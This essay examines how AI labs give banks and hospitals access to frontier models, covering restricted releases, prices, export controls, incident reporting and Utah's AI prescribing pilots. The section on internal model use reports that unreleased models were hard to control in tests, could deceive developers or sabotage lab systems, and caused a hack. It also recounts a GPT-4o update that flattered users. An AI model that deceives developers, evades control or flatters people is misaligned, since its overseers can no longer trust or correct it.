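Hospitals have had bad experiences with developer-led AI. In the 2010s, IBM worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York on Watson for Oncology, which took the details of a patient's cancer and ranked the possible treatments. IBM had access to some of the world's best cancer specialists, but nearly all of them worked at one hospital. Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz investigated the product for the health news site STAT in 2017 and heard from doctors abroad that its advice was biased towards American patients and methods. A Danish hospital dropped Watson after finding that its own doctors agreed with it in only about 33% of cases, though that doesn't prove Watson was wrong in the others.

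The following year, Ross and Swetlitz reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. The developers had trained Watson on a small number of invented patients instead of real records. Real patients may have problems that the people inventing cases didn't think to include, such as failing kidneys or a three-hour journey to the nearest radiotherapy machine.

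Some of this would be easier to avoid today. A hospital can give a general-purpose model its own treatment policies to read, as OpenAI's healthcare product allows, instead of waiting for the developer to retrain it. OpenAI's reviewers also come from many countries. But the hospital still has to check whether the model follows those policies for patients with several illnesses at once.

Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, built a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a thorough test. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

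The model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the first higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83%. The model caught just 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not already treated promptly, which is probably the most useful number for a hospital.

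In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched off the sepsis model because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts (Finlayson et al., *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The hospital could do this easily because its staff still knew how to look for sepsis without it.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to STAT, the new version relied less on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics, and Epic recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. That was a sensible response to the Michigan results, but a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to train or test a model well.

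The sepsis model shows that broad access doesn't always reveal faults by itself. Staff at hundreds of hospitals could see that many of its alerts were false, but they couldn't tell how many cases it missed without comparing its scores with the records of patients who turned out to have sepsis. It would have been more useful for a few hospitals to make that comparison before the others bought the model than for hundreds to simply turn it on.

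### Designing a use together

In joint design, a lab's engineers develop a use of AI with the people who will work with it. Goldman Sachs first used Claude for programming, and its success there gave the bank the confidence to try it on other work, chief information officer Marco Argenti says in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Anthropic's engineers then spent six months inside the bank helping develop agents for trade accounting and for taking on new clients, according to Capital Brief's *Goldman Sachs is developing 'AI agents' using Anthropic’s AI model*. They watched how staff used their computers and where work was delayed.

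Goldman already had rules-based software for most of these tasks, so it wanted the agents mainly for exceptions. If a bank handles 100 million transactions a day and 1% don't fit the rules, staff have to handle a million exceptions. In one of Argenti's examples, a client and spouse both own part of a company, so the bank has to run a separate identity check on the spouse. If the lab's engineers and the bank's staff are in the same room when an agent gets such a case wrong, they can fix the mistake that afternoon.

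Goldman also chose tasks that are relatively easy to check. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, notes that software can check a settlement amount that Claude extracts against the ledger entry. Argenti expects the same staff to handle five to ten times as many cases, but Capital Brief described the project as early-stage, with no launch date.

Joint design may help more firms when the partner is a supplier. FIS provides technology to thousands of financial institutions, and Anthropic's engineers have worked inside it to design an agent that investigates possible money laundering. PYMNTS reports in *FIS and Anthropic Collaborate to Enable Agent-First Banks* that BMO, a large Canadian bank, and Amalgamated Bank, a much smaller American one, were due to get the agent first, and that wider release was planned for the second half of 2026. Other banks could then buy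 it without designing anything. They should test the promised time savings themselves, because the announcement from FIS (2026) says in one sentence that the agent cuts investigations from "hours" to minutes and in another that it cuts them from "days".

The drawback of joint design is that a lab's chosen partners shape the product. Memorial Sloan Kettering was an excellent partner for IBM, but the resulting product suited other hospitals badly. An agent trained on exceptions from Goldman's clients may be good at tracing who owns a chain of companies, but a credit union might need one that can handle a farmer's handwritten accounts.

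Partners also learn first. Goldman now knows how to divide client checks between agents and staff. Its competitors may have to work that out themselves, or Anthropic's ten templates may help them. The templates include a KYC screener and a tool for reconciling ledgers, which are close to the two jobs Anthropic's engineers studied at Goldman. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used anything it learned there. If it did, smaller banks can benefit from Goldman's work by subscribing.

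A bank might normally refuse to help a lab on those terms, but a bank with a stake in the lab's deployment venture has a reason to share, because it earns money when its rivals buy what it helped design. Goldman has invested in both labs' ventures, and the Spanish bank BBVA is a founding partner in OpenAI's. Such stakes also give the largest banks, which can afford them, another advantage over the smallest.

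A lab could reduce these drawbacks by working with a rural hospital as well as a famous one, and by agreeing with its partners at the start which lessons it may share with others and how soon. Partners would probably resist such an agreement, since a head start is one of the main reasons to give a lab's engineers access.

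## Restricted, priced and delayed releases: how equal access is in practice

Anthropic's engineers worked on site at Goldman Sachs, but with a model that anyone could buy. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some of their strongest models to selected organisations first, and for a few weeks in June the US government decided who could have them. Even when anyone can buy a model, some customers get faster answers or higher usage limits than others. A lab that wants thousands of firms to search for uses therefore can't assume they have equal access.

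### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that can find previously unknown security flaws in software. On 7 April, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely and was giving it only to selected companies. A week later, the British government wrote to Anthropic that the government's AI Security Institute had found Mythos much better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. Anthropic was therefore probably not exaggerating the danger to advertise its product.

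Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

JPMorgan was the only bank on the public list. Within a week, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also testing Mythos, with encouragement from Trump administration officials, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, said everyone was trying to get the model, but that it was right to limit access for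 now.

European banks waited longer. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported in late April that access was days or weeks away. But at the end of May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said British banks still hadn't arranged access, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. In the United States, banks of all sizes were also concerned about access, according to a speech by Michelle Bowman that the Federal Reserve (2026) published on 1 May.

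It is hard to say how much the first banks gained. They learned of hundreds or thousands of minor flaws, some of which the model could combine into a serious attack, and they sometimes fixed in days what would once have taken weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) also found that the big banks were telling smaller ones what they had discovered. That helps a community bank with software that both banks use, but not with code that only the community bank runs.

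Sharing a list of flaws also doesn't teach others how to find them. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, one of the launch partners, told Reuters that his team spent a weekend working out how to use the model before they looked for any bugs. A community bank that got access later would have to do much the same work with fewer engineers.

One of Reuters' sources said small banks lacked the processing power to use Mythos. That is puzzling, because the model runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers. Price and a shortage of staff to make the repairs seem to be more likely obstacles.

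In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners supply software to other organisations. Choosing suppliers as defenders is sensible because a supplier that fixes its code protects all its customers. Small banks depend heavily on their suppliers, a credit official at one such bank told ProSight.

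Selecting organizations by how many people they affect would be a poor way to choose who looks for new uses. A clinic with nine doctors will never affect 100 million people, but it may have a need that no large hospital has noticed. Anthropic also gave its partners the model for security work, so a loan officer at JPMorgan probably got no more from it than one at a credit union.

By early June, about 50 of the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Adding thousands more partners in April might therefore have lengthened the backlog without making software much safer. Hospitals could create a similar backlog if they find uses for AI faster than anyone can test them.

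### Blocking uses instead of customers

Nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling a model of similar strength to the public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). A week earlier, the company had written that it did not have safeguards good enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It dealt with this by offering two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards, went to paying customers generally, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

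When safeguards in the current version, Fable 5.2, flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable Opus model still often answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser limits.

For a bank's lending or accounting, this is far closer to equal access than Project Glasswing was, because a small credit union gets the same help with a loan file as JPMorgan does. The drawback of the nine-week delay was that Anthropic also withheld everything Mythos Preview could do with loan files and clinic notes in order to restrict what it could do to computer networks.

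Hospitals do less well because medicine overlaps with biology. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that when Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models around the start of September, it said medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. If the safeguards had flagged 100 of every 1,000 questions from a hospital's infection specialists, they would now flag 15. A hospital that tested Fable 5 on infectious diseases in July may have been grading the weaker model's answers to some of its questions, and could have rejected a good use as a result.

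OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability, meaning it can, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work first, with more defenders to follow. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get the model first, then subscribers and API developers "in the coming days".

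Astra's safeguards can interrupt harmless work, and OpenAI warned that this might include long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, it may prompt the user to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. If that happens overnight, a large bank will have an engineer on duty, while a clinic won't find out until morning.

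### When the government chooses

The US government at first said it would leave release decisions to the labs. An executive order on 2 June set up voluntary cooperation on new models and said that the United States was not creating a licensing regime. About ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described this as exactly the licensing the order had ruled out.

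The controls barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it said it couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice. Any American hospital using Fable 5 therefore lost access because of a rule aimed at foreign nationals.

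The government had acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at the administration's request, AP (2026) reported.

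In an essay that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on 26 June, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that a lab earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay reduces what it can recover. He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

Ball's figure of 100 was close to the number of institutions the government had just approved. Customers couldn't use Fable 5 for nearly three of the about twelve weeks it was Anthropic's newest Fable model. But the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

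By September Ball was working for OpenAI, which has an interest in selling widely. His point about revenue still seems right, so labs will probably seldom keep access narrow for long. To earn as much from 100 customers as it does from more than a million businesses, OpenAI would need each of the 100 to spend at least 10,000 times as much as the average business does now.

### Price and limits

Labs charge for each token a model reads or writes. Mythos Preview cost its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Anthropic's best public model at the time. Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive, told Reuters that the company considers both safety and business needs when it sets prices. The organisations inside the programme had the least reason to worry about the price, because Anthropic also promised $100 million of free use. If the first 50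 partners had shared it equally, each would have received about $2 million.

Prices have fallen quickly since. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A small bank that waited from April to November could get a newer model for about a third of the price, although without its full abilities in cybersecurity.

Cheaper models narrow the gap further. In late September, OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra but 10 cents and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, a hundredth as much. A poor clinic can afford to try Luna on almost everything. But if Luna misses a dangerous combination of drugs, the clinic won't know whether Astra would have spotted it.

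Both labs also sell a "fast mode", in which the same model generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI's Ultrafast service, which runs on Cerebras chips, is faster still. OpenAI first offered it on GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 14 times the standard speed.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a community bank has $1,200 a month to test ideas on old loan files. The model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each file, and the bank needs 500 files to test one idea. Using the September prices for Astra, the bank could afford the following:

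| Model and speed | Cost per file | Files per month | Ideas tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, standard | 12 cents | 10,000 | 20 |
| Fable 5.2, fast | 24 cents | 5,000 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, work that can wait | 7.5 cents | 16,000 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 15 cents | 8,000 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | 30 cents | 4,000 | 8 |

Using Fable 5.2 in fast mode halves the bank's number of ideas. If 2% of ideas are valuable, as in the earlier search example, this cuts the bank's chance of finding at least one valuable idea from 33% to 18%.

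In return, the bank's staff spend less time waiting. A model that normally writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to write 1,000 tokens, or 8 seconds in fast mode. The bank pays an extra 12 cents to save 12 seconds, or $36 per hour saved. That is a good price if a doctor or a senior banker is waiting, but not if the person waiting is a clerk who costs $25 an hour. At night, when nobody is waiting, the bank gains nothing from the extra speed.

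### Which work needs speed

Live calls are the clearest case for a fast model, because a customer on the phone to a bank will notice a five-second silence. But Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for API customers explains that fast mode mainly speeds up the writing of an answer rather than shortening the wait for its first word, so it will help less on a call than the "2.5 times" speedup suggests. Clinics can need speed too, which is why Penda chose a faster model over a better one.

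Fraud checks on card payments are even more urgent, because the customer is waiting at the till. A bank would probably keep using simpler software for the first check and send only doubtful payments to a large model. But OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation advises heavy users to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, because faster increases may drop some requests to standard speed. If criminals tripled the number of suspicious payments within ten minutes, some checks could slow down when the bank most needed fast answers.

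Reviewing a day's loan files, appealing denied insurance claims and closing the monthly accounts can all be done overnight. In a separate *Fast mode* guide for its programming tool, Anthropic recommends standard speed for long unattended tasks. OpenAI also advises against fast mode for large batches.

The speed a firm gets can also depend on its location and supplier. OpenAI doesn't offer fast mode on GPT-6 Astra to customers who choose its option to keep data in the European Union. Anthropic doesn't sell its fast mode through Amazon, so Banner Health, which buys Claude that way, would need another supplier to get it.

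Ultrafast has the least equal access of these services. OpenAI tells customers in *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* that capacity is limited and that it will choose among them by "workload fit and availability". In October, Ultrafast for Astra was still an early test and API customers needed special access, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*.

A model's speed could affect how soon firms discover uses for it. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* predicts that they will be able to fit several rounds into one working day. If only a few banks can do the same, they will find uses sooner than the others. So the argument for giving many firms equal access to a model seems to apply to its speed as well.

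The argument is weaker for speed, though. A firm with the slow version can usually still run its trial overnight, which it couldn't do without the model. How long a trial takes also often depends more on the time staff need to judge the results than on the model's speed. And if fast answers use more of a lab's computing capacity, as their price suggests, giving them to everyone could mean the lab serves fewer customers.

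A lab could fill some Ultrafast places by lottery, as it could with early access to a model, to test whether speed helps firms find more good uses.

### Fairness and protection

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to letting labs choose who gets the best models. He argues that a few companies are creating a "permissioned frontier" where outsiders can work only if those companies agree. His essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* compares AI with the internet, whose open protocols let people build new industries without permission. He accepts that strong models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but sees this as a reason to let more researchers study them.

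The internet comparison supports the case for wide search, since nobody could have picked the founders of those industries in advance, but it is less helpful on misuse. A new use for a web page doesn't usually give criminals a way into every bank, but Mythos Preview could have come close to doing so. Its partners also needed time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months, so a head start of nine weeks was a meaningful part of the time available.

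These reasons justify limits on cybersecurity work and may justify a short delay. They don't justify letting a large hospital use a model for discharge letters while a small one waits, because using it for that is no more dangerous in a small hospital. If a lab did this, the most likely explanation would be commercial, such as rewarding its biggest customers. Limited computing capacity could also explain it, but the lab could then use a lottery to decide who gets access.

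Firms also need to know what limits apply to their access. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could worsen the model's answers without telling the customer, if the customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system. A bank building its own small fraud model could easily look like such a customer. It might then conclude that Claude was bad at the task and abandon the project.

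### Open-weight models as a way round

A firm can avoid most of these limits by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. Nobody can then put the firm on a waiting list or withdraw the model halfway through a 12-month trial. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, a hospital running an open-weight model could have carried on as usual. Running the model locally also keeps the hospital's records on site.

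Open-weight models help less when delays are short, because they trail the best closed models. If the gap is six months, a community bank shut out of Mythos Preview in April would have had to wait until October for an open-weight equivalent, but it could buy Fable 5 in June. Open-weight models would help more if a lab or government kept a model from small firms for a year, or if a firm's task didn't need the strongest model. Bank of America, for example, already uses open-weight models for simple sorting.

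Open-weight models don't remove financial inequalities either. Suppose a bank spends $10,000 a month on machines to run one and an engineer to maintain them. At Fable 5.2's price of 12 cents a file, the bank would need to process more than 83,000 files a month before its own machines were cheaper. A large bank may process that many in a day, but a credit union with 10,000 files a month would pay more than eight times as much to run its own machines as it would pay Anthropic. It could instead rent an open-weight model from a cloud company and pay only for what it used, but it would then have to send its customers' records to that company.

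Developers also learn less from open-weight models, because when a hospital runs one privately, the developer doesn't get even the usage records it would get from an API customer.

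## Incidents, monitoring and supervised pilots: the effect on safety and oversight

A developer that doesn't know how a hospital uses its model won't find out about the mistakes the model makes there. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment assumes that customers will run into problems while models are still fairly weak, and that the company will hear about those problems in time to fix them.

Users sometimes quickly catch problems that a company's own tests miss. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with bad ideas. Users complained within days, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI later admitted that it had released the update after good results in its own tests and a small user trial, even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Users could report this problem because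 flattery is easy to recognise. A wrong dose in a discharge summary is harder to catch, because few people can recognise the error and those who can may not read the summary.

### Releasing a model before it builds the next one

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no lab may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. He was amending a plan that Anthropic's chief executive had published two days earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei suggests a law that would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. His plan doesn't require a release, so the lab could spend that time testing in private.

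Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also postponed training its next model from November to January and recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Forecasters expect waiting periods to have modest effects. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that even a 60-day period would delay AI that far exceeds human abilities by only about four months, because research would continue with the best model already in use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

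The two plans would affect a bank or hospital very differently. Under Amodei's, a lab could keep its best model to itself for as long as it liked. Under Patel's, it would have a strong reason to release the model. Patel argues roughly as follows:

1. Building a successor is the most dangerous thing a lab can do with a model, since the successor will have all of the model's dangerous abilities and more.
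2. The problems a lab must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with that work.
3. A model that is too dangerous to release is therefore too dangerous to use for building its successor.
4. Labs won't keep their public models close to their internal ones unless someone makes them.

Patel makes a good case that the gap will grow. A release requires safeguards, user interfaces, agreements with cloud companies and legal work, none of which helps a lab build its next model. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage from Patel's essay that cites a leaked investor letter. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems now account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

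### Does safe internal use require safe public use?

The claim about subsets is too strong, because the public includes people who want to do harm. Suppose 100 million people use a model, and one in a million wants help making a weapon. The lab then has to stop 100 determined people, each of whom can keep trying. If only the lab's 5,000 employees use the model, and they are no more likely than the public to want such help, there is at most about a 1 in 200 chance that any of them does. So a lab could reasonably decide to use a model internally even if it considers the model too dangerous to sell.

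Patel replies that if a lab's monitors can't catch a user who is making a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch AI agents that are sabotaging the lab's own systems. But when a lab uses a model internally, it also has protections that it can't apply to 100 million customers. It can cut the agents off from the internet, restrict the files they can change and have engineers read much of their work.

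His argument is much stronger when the danger comes from the model itself. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two labs no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. The Axios story draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the labs to stop training new models. If a model deceives its developers, keeping it out of hospitals doesn't limit what it may do inside the lab. Mills notes that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

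The reverse inference, from a trouble-free public release to a model that can safely build its successor, is weaker still. AdamYedidia, who found most of Patel's essay convincing, doubts that such a release is good evidence. Patel's exceptions add to the doubt, because he would let labs put safeguards on the public version and even make it refuse advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos to build a successor as long as Fable, the version with safeguards, was on public sale. Banks and clinics would spend 90 days trying Fable on loan files and patient letters, and the lab would then use Mythos for AI research, which the public hadn't been able to test.

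Ninety days is also too short to reveal many of the harms that matter in finance and healthcare. A bank that started a 12-month lending trial on the day of release would be a quarter of the way through it by day 90.

Patel's rule could also encourage labs to hurry. He says they should take the time to build proper safeguards, but each extra week of testing before a release would also delay the next model by a week. A lab could also try to satisfy the rule by pricing a model so high that hardly anyone used it, so a regulator would have to decide how many users were enough.

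Without such a rule, labs may keep their best models to themselves and sell products made with them for business, science and other fields, an idea that Mills says is popular with some insiders. Companies could then experiment only within the limits of those products. A hospital, for example, would get a finished tool for writing appeals to insurers, but it couldn't try the underlying model on a problem the lab had never heard of.

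### Who noticed, and how late

Documented failures in finance and healthcare show how long problems can go unnoticed. In 2024, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press investigated Whisper, an OpenAI model that turns speech into text and sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but Nabla had built a medical note-taking tool on it. More than 30,000 clinicians used the tool, which had transcribed about seven million visits.

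The best evidence came from outside the clinics. Allison Koenecke and colleagues had tested Whisper on more than 13,000 short recordings, few of which resembled a consultation, and found invented text in about 1%. More than a third of the inventions could have done harm, for example by adding violence or a false association to what the speaker had said. Nabla deleted its recordings to protect patients' data, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in a note couldn't check it against the audio. Whisper had been publicly available for two years by the time the story appeared. OpenAI said it was working to reduce the inventions, using researchers' findings.

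In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported an error in a commercial program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program chose too few Black patients. No doctor could have seen this in a single case, but the researchers had a hospital's records for thousands of patients. They contacted the developer, which found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million people, and together they worked out a change that reduced the bias by 84%. The feedback worked very well once the researchers had found the error, but hospitals had used such programs for years before anyone checked.

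In finance, bad customer service is fairly easy to notice, but firms can take a while to admit it. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 agents and satisfying customers as well as people did. Fifteen months later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started hiring people again. OpenAI's usage records would have shown heavy use throughout this period, but not the lower quality.

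Commonwealth Bank of Australia learned faster because its staff objected. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts, saying a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. About a month later the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

Borrowers whom a lender wrongly rejects can't easily do the same, because they don't know whom else it approved. Uncovering unfair rejections can take an official with the power to demand the lender's records. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the attorney general of Massachusetts that its automated underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that the company had failed to test for this.

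These cases aren't a representative sample, and some involve older software rather than a frontier model. Journalists and regulators can only report failures that someone noticed, so the typical failure probably takes longer to discover than these did.

### What gets lost on the way to the lab

People at several stages have to report a mistake before a lab learns of it. Suppose a supplier builds a hospital tool on a lab's model, and the tool makes 1,000 serious errors in a year. Staff notice 100 of them and report 50 to their hospitals' safety teams. The hospitals pass 10 of those reports to the supplier, which passes five to the lab.

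A law that made hospitals and suppliers pass on every report would raise the total from five to 50. Better checking alone, if it helped staff notice half of all errors, would raise it to 25. Both together would raise it to 250. A reporting duty therefore helps a lot even if staff miss most errors, but it can't bring in reports of errors they haven't noticed.

Confidentiality can leave each party with only part of the information about an incident. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital paranoid and spent three weeks there. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had told him. OpenAI might have had the conversation but had no way of knowing that the man was in hospital. Similarly, if a hospital's contract bars the lab from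 storing its messages and the hospital discovers an error months later, the lab can't look up what its model wrote.

A lab's own monitoring doesn't fill the gap, because it mostly looks for misuse, and a wrong dose looks like any other text.

Firms also have reasons not to report problems. A bank that reports a lending error to its AI supplier creates a document that a rejected applicant's lawyer could ask for. And if the bank can fix the problem by rewriting a prompt, it may see no point in telling anyone. A supervised pilot makes reporting a condition of using the AI.

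### Doctronic's first five months in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system, owned by Doctronic, can renew about 190 common drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, but not painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections. According to Medical Economics (2026), it must pass a case to a physician if a patient describes worrying symptoms or if two drugs may interact.

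Oversight decreases as the system builds a track record. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the AI handles that class alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the threshold at 250 patients, which could mean far fewer reviews. Fortune (2026) reports that the company will check a random 10% of later cases.

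The early results are a good argument for supervision. Doctronic had said before the launch that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the AI passed the other 28% to a physician.

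Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them, compared with about six if the agreement rate were 99.2%. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, and a physician who disagrees isn't always right. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. But the pilot revealed the difference while a physician was still checking every recommendation, and if Doctronic had gone on sale without that check, those 65 renewals would have gone to pharmacies.

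The later 10% sample will be much less informative about rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 renewals will include about ten dangerous ones, and the sample will have a 35% chance of missing all of them.

Doctors who didn't take part in the pilot may not be able to help catch bad renewals. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) found that the doctor who first prescribed a drug gets no alert when the AI renews it, although the renewal goes into a database that medical record systems can read. A family doctor who knows that a patient faints on a blood pressure drug is most likely to spot a bad renewal, but they have to open the patient's record to learn of it.

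In April, Utah's own Medical Licensing Board demanded an immediate shutdown, and its members said they had been "blindsided", Medical Economics (2026) reports. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy continued the pilot. It said physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, which are the point of the pilot. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

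### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

Utah went further in October, when the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a system that examines photographs of an adult's face along with structured medical information, then selects from a fixed list of creams and other topical treatments. The system can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

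The two pilots compare like this:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Start and refill topical acne treatments |
| A physician approves each prescription | For the first 250 in each drug class | For the first 100 patients |
| Review after that | A random 10% | Daily, up to the 500th patient; then a weekly sample |
| Agreement with clinicians that the company reported at launch | 99.2% | More than 96% |

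Acne is a sensible place to start, since a poor choice of cream will usually cause nothing worse than a rash. But if the physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among the 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they found none among 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%.

Physicians who review the cases also see only what the patient told the AI. If the list includes one of the acne creams that doctors advise against during pregnancy, and a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, both the AI and the reviewer will approve it. Someone would have to ask her again later to find out. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, so it is encouraging that Utah's new pilots involve outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

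Nolla's contract with the state assigns responsibility more clearly than most software contracts do. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company is fully responsible for monitoring the system throughout the 12-month pilot. It can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause, and it can't advertise the pilot as a state endorsement.

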